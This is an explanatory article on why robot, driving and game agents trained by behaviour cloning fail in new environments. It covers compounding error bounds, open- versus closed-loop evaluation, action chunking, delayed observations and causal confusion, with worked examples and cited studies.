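# Why agents trained by imitation often fail outside their training environments: video games, driving and robotic manipulation

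## Learning to act by copying, and what counts as a new environment

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a computer-controlled game character, learns a skill from recordings of an expert. The expert is usually a person at the controls but can also be a hand-written program. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and adjusts its behavior to increase a numerical reward. Showing a robot how to fold a shirt is often easier than writing down a formula for a good fold, and safer than letting the robot experiment. A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that agents often perform well where the experts made the recordings but badly once the level, town, camera or object changes.

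A *demonstration* is a recording of what an expert observed and did while doing a task. A *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to get from demonstrations to a policy is behaviour cloning, which *CLAP* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from videos of people, describes as a prevalent approach in robot learning. It treats acting as a prediction problem. Each demonstration breaks up into moments, and each moment supplies a pair: an observation (a camera image, perhaps with the car's speed or the arm's joint angles) and the action the expert took. A ten-minute drive logged ten times a second yields 6,000 pairs. Training pools the pairs from all the demonstrations and looks for the policy whose outputs come closest, on average, to the expert's actions:

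$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_{\theta}(o_i),\,a_i\big)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the observation and the expert's action in pair $i$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is now almost always a neural network, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the policy's output gets further from the expert's action. The sum divided by $N$ is the average penalty, and "arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes this average smallest, written $\theta^{*}$.

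Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the two usual choices of loss. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the loss is the squared distance between the expert's action and the policy's. If the expert steered 10 degrees and the policy outputs 12, the penalty is 4. For a choice among buttons, the policy outputs a probability for each button and the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the button the expert pressed. The penalty is about 0.22 when $p$ is 0.8 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. In both cases a computer works out which small change to $\theta$ would lower the average penalty on a batch of pairs, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Then training stops and the policy runs on its own. For robots that take instructions in words, the policy takes the instruction as an input along with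 the observation, as in the formula given in the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

The average covers only situations the expert encountered. The formula also treats each pair separately, as if the agent's action at one moment did not affect what it sees next. It has no term for staying on the road or finishing the level.

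### ALVINN

The usual historical example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The network described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) was tiny by present standards. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one input recording whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings a moment earlier. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 steering outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. The correct output for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead.

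Pomerleau trained the 1989 ALVINN network on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, for which a program could supply the correct curve, rather than on a human's driving. The version that copied a person came in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990), which trained the network on a human driver's steering until it could take over, in under five minutes. The camera image was the observation and the driver's current steering direction was the action, so this was behaviour cloning as defined by the formula above.

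It immediately ran into a problem that still shapes the field. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back there. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each camera image sideways in quarter-metre steps, seven to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match. Long straight stretches were also a problem, because a network trained on nothing else for several minutes loses its ability to handle curves and learns to always steer straight. To guard against this, Pomerleau kept a constantly refreshed store of 200 varied road scenes for training.

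With these measures ALVINN drove on a dirt track, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway. The same training method worked in all these situations, but each network was specific to the situation it was trained for, and Pomerleau was still working on ways to combine the networks into one system.

ALVINN also had trouble at forks in the road, where either direction was right. It could favour first one and then the other, making the van waver. A policy trained with squared error to output a single steering angle can fail in a worse way. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle 20 degrees to the left and half 20 degrees to the right, the angle with the lowest average squared error is zero, which steers straight into the obstacle. Many newer policies therefore output a distribution of possible actions and draw one from it.

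### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

There are two ways to test a policy, and they can give opposite results. An *open-loop test* shows the policy recorded observations and measures how closely its outputs match what the expert did. A *closed-loop test* lets the policy act, so that its own actions determine what it observes next. In an open-loop test on new simulated pictures, ALVINN chose a curve within two steps of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then drove the van 400 metres along a path through a wooded part of the campus, which was a closed-loop test.

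Suppose a driving policy matches the expert almost perfectly on recorded frames, but steers the car half a degree too far to the left. In the open-loop test this flaw barely raises the measured error, because the next frame comes from the recording, where the expert is in the centre of the lane whatever the policy predicted. When the policy drives the car itself at 15 metres per second, half a degree carries the car about 13 centimetres sideways every second. If nothing corrects it, the car is 1.3 metres out of place after ten seconds, and the camera shows a view that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. The training formula placed no constraint on what the policy does there. Researchers call the difference between the observations in training and those the policy meets when it acts *covariate shift*, and the growth of error that can follow from it *compounding error*.

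Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that an open-loop test scores a policy in the expert's situations, while a closed-loop test scores it in the situations the policy itself brings about. They add that an open-loop test can also underrate a capable policy, because it penalises good alternatives to the expert's actions, such as overtaking a moment later than the recorded driver did. Averaging the score over all steps can also hide important errors. For example, closing the gripper at the right instant may take only two of the 200 steps in a robot demonstration, so a policy that gets just those two wrong never picks anything up, even though it agrees with the expert 99% of the time.

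Researchers still use open-loop tests because they are safe and repeatable and take few resources. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, accepts them only as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. Some researchers now run open-loop and closed-loop tests side by side. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) pairs 5,000 multiple-choice questions about video games with a track in which a smaller set of models plays the games, and *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares policies' errors on recorded data with their success on a physical arm.

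The label "closed-loop" is also worth checking. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes driving tests that close the loop only partly. In NAVSIM, the policy makes a single plan, which the test follows for four seconds among replayed traffic without letting the policy revise it. Bench2Drive runs in a fully reactive simulator, but its default controller can replace the policy's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, so the policy may never face the results of its own mistakes.

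### Four degrees of novelty

"It works in new environments" can describe a robot that finds its cup ten centimetres from the usual spot or one that tidies a stranger's kitchen. These cases differ enough that it helps to separate four degrees of novelty.

| What is new | Video game | Driving | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state in a familiar environment | The character begins a known level from a different spot | The car begins on a known street, half a metre off centre | The usual cup stands ten centimetres to the left |
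| Appearance or layout | A new level of the same game | The known town in heavy rain, or with roadworks | The usual bench with new lighting or a moved camera |
| Held-out environment | A game absent from the training data | A town absent from the training data | A kitchen absent from the training data |
| Task | Collecting every coin, after demonstrations of racing to the exit | Parking, after demonstrations of following a lane | Rotating a bottle, after demonstrations of picking it up |

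The strict version of each test is *zero-shot*, meaning the policy gets no further training in the new conditions before the test. If the policy is first trained further on even a few new demonstrations (*fine-tuning*), the test instead measures how much extra data and training it needs to adapt.

Success at one degree of novelty does not show that a policy will succeed at the next. A driving policy that recognizes a street by its landmarks might recover from any starting position on that street but fail in the next town. A policy can also succeed by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right action, a fault known as *causal confusion*, and no test will reveal this until the cue disappears. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses Procgen, a set of video games, as its running example. In Procgen, a program generates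 every level from a number, and the standard procedure trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. The new levels resemble the training levels because the same program generates both, but a different game need not resemble them. A policy may also be able to navigate any kitchen and still be unable to perform a task there that nobody demonstrated.

The four degrees rank how much of the training situation stays the same, not how difficult the change is. A moved camera might do more harm than an unfamiliar room filmed from the usual angle. For robots, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes more finely, and independently of the four degrees, by whether they alter the image, the instruction, the action required, or some combination. A new table colour alters only the image. Moving the carrot alters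 the image and the action. Swapping the carrot for a courgette alters all three, which is why new objects fit awkwardly in the table above. A cup in another colour only looks different, but one with another shape may need a grip the policy never learned. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about cups, that recognising a new one does not establish how to hold it.

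Some changes barely show in the image but alter how the world responds to the agent's actions, such as a full bottle in place of an empty one, or ice on the road. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these changes of dynamics and distinguishes them from changes in what the agent is supposed to achieve.

Machine learning researchers usually set aside part of the recordings as "held-out" data for testing. If those frames come from the same town as the training frames, they don't test the agent in a new town. The test is also open-loop, meaning that it compares the agent's predicted actions with the recorded ones without letting the agent drive. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the agent can control a car or handle a new town, which are the things a prospective user most wants to know.

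### The generalisation gap

The *generalisation gap* is the fall in closed-loop performance from familiar to changed conditions. Following Kirk and colleagues, with the notation simplified:

$$\text{gap}(\pi)=R(\pi,\text{familiar})-R(\pi,\text{changed})$$

where $R$ is the policy's average score, for instance the percentage of attempts that succeed. There are two ways to state the result. The subtraction gives a drop in percentage points. Dividing that drop by the familiar score gives a relative drop. With invented numbers:

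| Policy | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% |
| B | 30% | 15% | 15 | 50% |
| C | 90% | 9% | 81 | 90% |
| D | 9% | 9% | 0 | 0% |

Policy A loses twice as many percentage points as policy B, but B loses a larger share of its original performance. Either can appear more robust if a writer reports how much performance "fell by" without saying whether the figure is in percentage points or a percentage of the original performance.

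Policy D has the smallest gap in the table but is useless. As Kirk and colleagues warn, an agent that acts at random will probably show a gap of zero because it has no skill to lose. A small gap may also mean only that the new conditions happened to be easier. If the two scores use different scales, as points in two different games do, subtracting them may be meaningless. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging a policy first by its performance in the changed conditions and using the gap as a supplement. The gap is useful when a user cares more about avoiding surprises than about the best average result, since a policy with a small gap performs in service much as it did in testing.

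Policies C and D both succeed 9% of the time in the changed conditions, and only a closed-loop test under familiar conditions can tell them apart. C does well only in familiar conditions, so it has learned to do the task in a way that depends on something in its surroundings, and the useful next step is to identify it. D does poorly everywhere, so the change in conditions explains none of its failures. It may have had too few demonstrations, or its own small errors may carry it off course even on the street where the expert drove.

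## How small errors carry a policy away from its demonstrations

A policy can drive off the road even on the street where the expert drove, in the same car and weather. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a case from a racing video game. A person drove around a track, and a linear formula learned from the recordings to turn each screen image into a steering angle. Its error on held-out frames was close to its error on the training frames, so it had not just memorised the recordings. The car still fell off the track three or four times a lap, however much driving data was added. The same formula drove almost without falling once the expert also labelled images from the policy's own driving, so it was not too simple for the track. A later section covers this method, called DAgger.

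The cause was compounding error. Each steering mistake left the car with a view that was rare in the recordings, where the policy was more likely to make another mistake. The policy's own actions therefore caused the covariate shift.

### From one mistake to T²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much this can hurt performance. Consider a task of $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each step a car spends off the road. The expert always takes the same action in the same situation. The policy's error rate, $\varepsilon$, is the fraction of steps on which it picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert encounters. An open-loop test estimates this number. The calculation concerns the extra penalty when the policy acts for itself.

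The argument has four steps. It is a slightly simplified version of the line-by-line proof in Sokolov's lecture slides, *Behavioral Cloning* (2018).

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has taken exactly the expert's actions. It is therefore in a situation the expert could have been in, and it has incurred no extra cost. Its chance of making the first mistake at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, its error rate at that step in the expert's situations.
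2. The chance that the first mistake has happened by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$. The average of these rates over the whole task is $\varepsilon$, so the sum can never exceed $T\varepsilon$.
3. After the first mistake, the error rate gives no information about what the policy will do, because it describes only the expert's situations. So assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost at any one step is then at most $T\varepsilon$.
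4. There are $T$ steps, so the total extra cost is at most $T\times T\varepsilon$.

With $J$ for expected total cost, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi^{*}$ for the expert, the result is

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

If the policy got back on course immediately after each mistake, the extra cost would be at most $T\varepsilon$. The second factor of $T$ comes from the steps that follow a mistake, since a longer task gives the policy more time to stay off course as well as more chances to make mistakes.

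A worked example makes the difference concrete. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and the first mistake spoils every later step, as when a car drives into a ditch. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected cost as a sum. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it then costs that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total:

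$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\;=\;T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{T}\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$, an error rate of one step in a thousand, the formula gives these costs:

| Steps $T$ | Each mistake costs one step ($T\varepsilon$) | First mistake spoils the rest | Upper limit ($T^{2}\varepsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
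| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 100 steps the policy loses 4.9 steps on average instead of 0.1, and doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. About 90% of the 100-step runs contain no mistakes and the rest lose about 51 steps each, so someone who watched five runs could easily conclude that the policy was flawless.

A second mistake might undo the first, but this helps very little. Sokolov gives the example of a program that labels a sequence by copying its own previous label, with a small chance of flipping it at each position. A second flip restores the right label, but it is as rare as the first, so with the same numbers as above the expected cost is still 4.7.

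Some policies reach the upper limit. Sokolov gives an example that works like a fork in the road at the first step. A policy that takes the wrong branch 10% of the time and is perfect everywhere else averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps, which is again an error rate of 0.001. It loses all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, or an average of 10 steps per run. An open-loop test would score it the same as the policy in the table, though it loses twice as many steps.

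Rajaraman and colleagues object that behaviour cloning would solve the 2010 example after a single demonstration, since that demonstration includes the one decision that matters. The example shows how much loss a policy with a given error rate can suffer, but not whether training would produce such a policy. They therefore constructed a harder case, in which the policy sometimes reaches situations that no demonstration covered and has no information about what the expert would do there. With $S$ possible situations and $N$ demonstrations, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $ST^{2}/N$ for every learning method, including methods that can question the expert during practice. Behaviour cloning achieves that rate, so no other method does better in the worst case in this setting.

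How much damage mistakes do in practice depends on whether they are reversible. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proved that if the expert could take over after any single mistake and limit the damage to $u$, the extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. On a wide road $u$ might be a few steps, and on a cliff path it is close to $T$. Here $\varepsilon$ has to be the error rate in the situations the policy itself brings about, which can't be measured from a recording of good driving. The expert's ability to recover also doesn't help a policy that never saw the expert recover. Bagnell adds that $T$ is best read as the length of time for which one mistake can keep having effects. For this purpose, a ten-hour drive on which every wobble dies out within seconds is a series of short tasks.

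### When a longer task carries no extra penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the penalty for length disappears under certain assumptions. For over a decade, many researchers had taken the $T^{2}$ result to mean that behaviour cloning was inherently poor at long tasks. Foster and colleagues trained with the logarithmic loss, the $-\ln p$ penalty for choosing among buttons. Their proof starts from the probability $\rho$ that a whole run contains any disagreement with the expert, rather than from the error rate per step, as Ross and Bagnell's does.

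Two facts make $\rho$ convenient. A run without any disagreement loses nothing, so if the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. And $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the policy is at the controls, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Measured over whole runs, then, the gap between the expert's situations and the policy's own does no extra harm. Training with the logarithmic loss keeps $\rho$ small when there are many demonstrations, which leads to

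$$\text{expected reward lost}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that training could choose from, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ (invented numbers), the policy loses at most 14% of the maximum reward, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

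This does not contradict the table above. In the table, the error rate per step stays fixed as the task gets longer, so the chance of at least one mistake climbs from about 10% at 100 steps to 63% at 1,000. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, so a longer task also means longer demonstrations. Under their assumptions, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run need not rise.

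This result depends on three assumptions. First, the total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn a point, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much better than $T^{2}$. Second, the policy must use the same adjustable numbers at every step, as nearly all neural network policies do. With a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$ and the quadratic penalty returns, which makes the result consistent with that of Rajaraman and colleagues. Third, the expert must be deterministic. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as people do, the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $T^{2}$ when every step carries reward.

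The most doubtful assumption is that the expert's own policy is among the candidates. Nine years earlier, Bagnell called this kind of assumption far too strict for machine learning in general. In the racing game, a linear formula was good enough to get round the track, but there is no reason to think any linear formula reproduces a person's steering exactly. If none does, some error remains however many laps the person records, and it can still compound.

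Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game BeamRider, using agents trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. They varied the length of the task and scaled the reward to match. The cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with length in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, so long tasks do not by themselves make behaviour cloning fail. But the experts were trained networks, which are easier for another network to copy than people are.

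### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Counting disagreements works for button presses but not for steering angles or joint positions, because a policy that outputs 10.003 degrees where the expert chose 10 has disagreed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. A learner that sees $n$ exact samples of a smooth curve can predict the rest of the curve to within about $1/n$, but the probability that a prediction is exactly right is zero. So $\rho$ equals 1 from the start, and the guarantees based on it are vacuous.

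How far a policy drifts from its demonstrations depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. A one-millimetre deviation that grows by 5% at each step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200, while one that shrinks by 5% at each step soon becomes negligible.

One might expect trouble only in systems that are unstable to begin with, such as a pole balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues looked at the opposite kind. In their systems the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. They proved that behaviour cloning can still fail badly there. For any method that learns only from the demonstrations and produces what they call a simple policy, there is a system in their family on which

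$$\text{error when acting}\;\ge\;C\,\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;c\}$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the small error that a good method can achieve in the expert's situations with $n$ demonstrations, $C$ is a constant, and $c$ is a constant that depends on how smooth the policy is. At $T=100$, the factor $1.05^{T}$ is about 130.

The proof uses two vehicles that both settle down if nobody touches the controls. The corrections an expert makes to steady either vehicle would make the other sway more and more. There are too few demonstrations to tell which vehicle the policy will be driving. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the demonstrations, and any smooth policy that matches them destabilises one of the two. The policy's own corrections cause the swaying, with each one responding to an error that an earlier correction made.

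A simulation of one such system supports this. A standard policy trained with squared error drifted further and further from the expert. Controllers that did nothing or issued random commands did worse at first, but their errors stopped growing and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy.

This is a worst case, and it applies only to "simple" policies, which are smooth, look only at the current state, and either are deterministic or add the same kind of randomness everywhere. The construction no longer works if a policy lacks any one of these properties. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in stages, lack the third, and they drifted less in the simulation. Policies that commit to several actions at a time lack the second, and they drifted even less. A learner that knew how the system responds could restrict itself to policies that keep the system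 steady. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when the system itself is unstable, no method with only ordinary expert demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

Walker2d has continuous actions, yet Foster and colleagues found that error there did not grow with episode length. A cloned robot policy's error can grow exponentially, but experiments are needed to show how often it does.

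### Committing to several actions, and shaking the expert

An *action chunk* is a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts from one observation. The robot carries out some or all of them before the policy takes in a new observation, so the policy can't respond to changes in the meantime. Nearly all recent large robot policies work this way.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors don't grow exponentially in a system that settles by itself if the policy commits to long enough sequences of actions, called chunks. In such a system, frequent corrections by the policy can make errors compound. With longer chunks, each disturbance mostly dies away before the next correction. Many robot arms meet these conditions because the policy only sets a target position for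 the gripper, and a fast, conventional controller moves the arm there and holds it steady.

A walking robot does not regain its balance by itself, and chunking will not stop it from falling over. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues instead added random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings, so that the data also show what the expert does after a push. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted camera images served the same purpose in 1990, but software generated those images, whereas here the expert actually goes off course. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from moderate pushes. Unlike earlier methods, this one does not require anyone to go back to the expert after seeing where the policy fails.

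In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding enough noise during the demonstrations improved the policy greatly, about as much as methods that repeatedly return to the expert. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse than noise alone, partly because the early policies fell over so quickly that the situations they reached were of little use for training. On real hardware, the noise shakes the robot, which is risky if it is holding something fragile, such as a glass.

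### Old observations work as well as chunks

A simpler and more popular explanation of why chunking works is that it reduces the number of decisions. A policy that commits to ten actions at a time makes a tenth as many, so $T$ in the $T^{2}\varepsilon$ formula becomes $T/10$. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (August 2026), using a policy that acts on delayed observations. At every step, this policy chooses one new action based on what the camera showed several steps earlier, so it makes as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy. If chunking worked by reducing the number of decisions, the delayed policy should perform no better than the single-step one.

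Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion policies on two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, LIBERO and Robomimic. LIBERO-90, the largest group, has 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The table gives success rates in the training environments, using the best chunk length and delay for each row. The last column is for a policy that draws a new random delay at every step.

| Tasks | Single-step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
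|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

The fixed delay beat chunking by almost five percentage points on LIBERO-90 and trailed it by only two on LIBERO-10, so making fewer decisions cannot be what keeps the policy from failing on these tasks.

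An older image can be more useful than the current one partly because of how people move. In one task, the demonstrator reaches for a drawer handle, pauses for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. The image doesn't change during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell whether to wait or pull. An image from before the pause shows how long ago the gripper arrived. Across LIBERO-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one did. This doesn't fully explain the benefit of chunking, which also helped a good deal on several tasks where the current image predicted the action as well as the older one.

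The rest has to do with compounding error. Suppose the robot is a distance $d$ from where the expert would be. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, a policy that acts on the current observation may choose an action that is also wrong by $d$, which puts the robot $2d$ away after one step, $4d$ after two, and $2^{T}d$ after $T$. If the policy acts on an observation from $k$ steps ago, its actions reflect the smaller deviation at that time. Each of the next $k$ actions then adds at most $d$, so the deviation grows to at most $(k+1)d$ instead of $2^{k}d$. Over 20 steps with $k=10$, the deviation grows by a factor of at most 121 instead of about a million. The older observation helps because it contains less of the policy's own accumulated error, and the calculation is the same whether the policy issues the ten actions as a chunk or one at a time with a delay.

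This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' account, in which the harm also comes from a policy reacting too quickly to its own mistakes. But it suggests that committing to a fixed sequence matters less than it seemed.

On the Robomimic task Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovers only about half of chunking's gain over the single-step policy. Lazzati and colleagues argue that a chunked policy has in effect learned 20 predictors, one for each time lag, and that using many of them adds robustness, as averaging several models does. Random delays use all the lags without committing to a sequence, and they recover most of the difference. On a real Franka arm, with three tasks and 50 attempts per method on each, a fixed delay also beat the single-step policy but generally not chunking, while random delays matched or beat chunking.

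These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delays no longer worked as well as chunking, though performance improved a great deal when the policy issued its actions in blocks of five. People probably do not revise their movements that often, so at that speed several successive actions belong to one human decision, and it matters to keep them together.

### Better predictions without better play

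If errors compound, a policy can get steadily better at predicting the expert's actions without getting better at the task. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) report a case of this in *KlaskTron-IL*. They studied Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs from under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal, using a robotic version and a simulator of it. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning, which supplied up to 5 million steps of simulated play, more than a day's worth at the robot's 50 actions per second.

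They trained the same small neural network five times on each of four amounts of data. They measured its predictions by $R^{2}$, the share of the variation in the expert's actions that the predictions account for, where 1 would be perfect.

| Steps of expert play | $R^{2}$ on held-out expert states | Closed-loop gap to the expert, in goal difference per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.44 | about 0.015 |
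| 250,000 | 0.57 | about 0.015 |
| 1 million | 0.62 | about 0.015 |
| 5 million | 0.67 | about 0.015 |

The open-loop score rose clearly at every stage, but the closed-loop gap stayed flat over a sixtyfold increase in data. The network trained on the most data touched the ball more and reacted faster, but this did not improve its goal difference.

The policies' failures also fit with compounding error. A version trained on 80,000 steps of human play followed the ball well until a collision pushed its peg somewhere the players had rarely been. It then drifted to the wall, and over many games its pegs spent much of their time along the edges of the board, where the human players' pegs did not go. Sohm and colleagues also ran the 5-million-step policy on the physical robot against a person. The policy engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert program and was slower to return after losing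 contact. The slowest tenth of its returns took at least 5.6 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for the expert program.

Compounding error is a likely explanation for the flat gap, but the experiment does not prove it. An opponent also pushes the policy into unfamiliar positions, and Sohm and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the policy's own mistakes. They tried only one architecture, with two layers of 64 units. Its $R^{2}$ of 0.67 leaves a third of the variation unexplained, and a larger network might have explained some of it. The gap is also small. Episodes last at most five seconds and most contain no goal, so noise could hide a modest improvement. The result does not refute Foster and colleagues, whose guarantee does not cover continuous actions or a network too small to reproduce the expert, but it shows that an ordinary setup can fall outside the guarantee's conditions.

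### Unfamiliar from the first step

All of this happens in the environment where the expert made the demonstrations. The four-step argument assumes that, until its first mistake, the policy is in a situation the expert could have been in. The later theory also assumes that the policy starts where the expert started, in a world that responds in the same way. These assumptions fail when a car is placed in a new town, because the first image is unfamiliar before the policy has done anything.

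Drift still makes matters worse in the new town. Suppose the policy errs on one step in a thousand on the familiar streets and one in twenty in the new town, and that the first mistake again spoils every later step. Over 100 steps, the expected number of bad steps rises from 4.9 to 81. The formula takes the error rate as given, so it doesn't explain why the rate should be fifty times higher a few streets away.

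To tell the two problems apart, researchers can record the expert driving in the new town and score the policy on those frames. If the policy matches the expert's actions but still crashes when it drives, the likely cause is its own drift. If it doesn't match them, it would fail even if errors never compounded.

The remedies for drift help less with the second problem. Lazzati and colleagues' argument for using old observations assumes that training and testing start from the same kinds of state, because otherwise an earlier image is no more familiar than a later one. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the image from half a second ago is as unfamiliar as the current one. Noise in the demonstrations covers states near the expert's path, but only in the rooms where the expert worked. Predicting actions in chunks means that a policy that misreads an image takes more wrong actions in a row. Whether the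 policy misreads the image depends on which image features it learned to use.

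## How a policy learns cues that accompany the right action without causing it

A camera image usually contains several cues that help predict the expert's next action, but only some of them are the expert's reasons for it. Behaviour cloning lowers the training loss by using any cue that predicts the action well, whether or not the expert acted on it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two policies learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard blacked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both policies match the recorded driver closely. On the road, the policy without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other never starts braking, because it brakes only when the light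 is on and the light comes on only after the brakes are applied.

A policy that learns to brake when the brake light is on has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause, an error called *causal confusion*. A test on held-out recordings can't reveal the mistake, because the light accompanies braking in those recordings too. When the policy drives the car, the light depends on the policy's own braking instead of the expert's, so it no longer indicates when the expert would brake.

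Suppose a driver brakes for 10 consecutive frames in every 100, and a light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. In the recordings, the driver brakes on 9 of the 10 frames with the light on, so $P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on}) = 0.9$. If a passenger switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would brake on only 10% of those frames, the usual rate. Statisticians write this as $P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.1$, where "do" marks a value that somebody sets rather than observes. Behaviour cloning estimates $P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})$. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a policy that matches the expert under every such manipulation must depend on exactly the inputs that the expert's action depends on.

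The brake light is one kind of *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not outside it. It fails as soon as the policy drives, even on the expert's own street. Other shortcuts last longer. A policy that has learned to slow down at a certain billboard, because a sharp bend follows it, could pass every closed-loop test in the same town and still drive off the road in another.

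### Adding the previous action to the input

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues gave the policy the previous action as an extra input in five standard tasks. The tasks were MountainCar (in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

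All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The scores of policies that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the one that didn't, but it earned less reward when it played.

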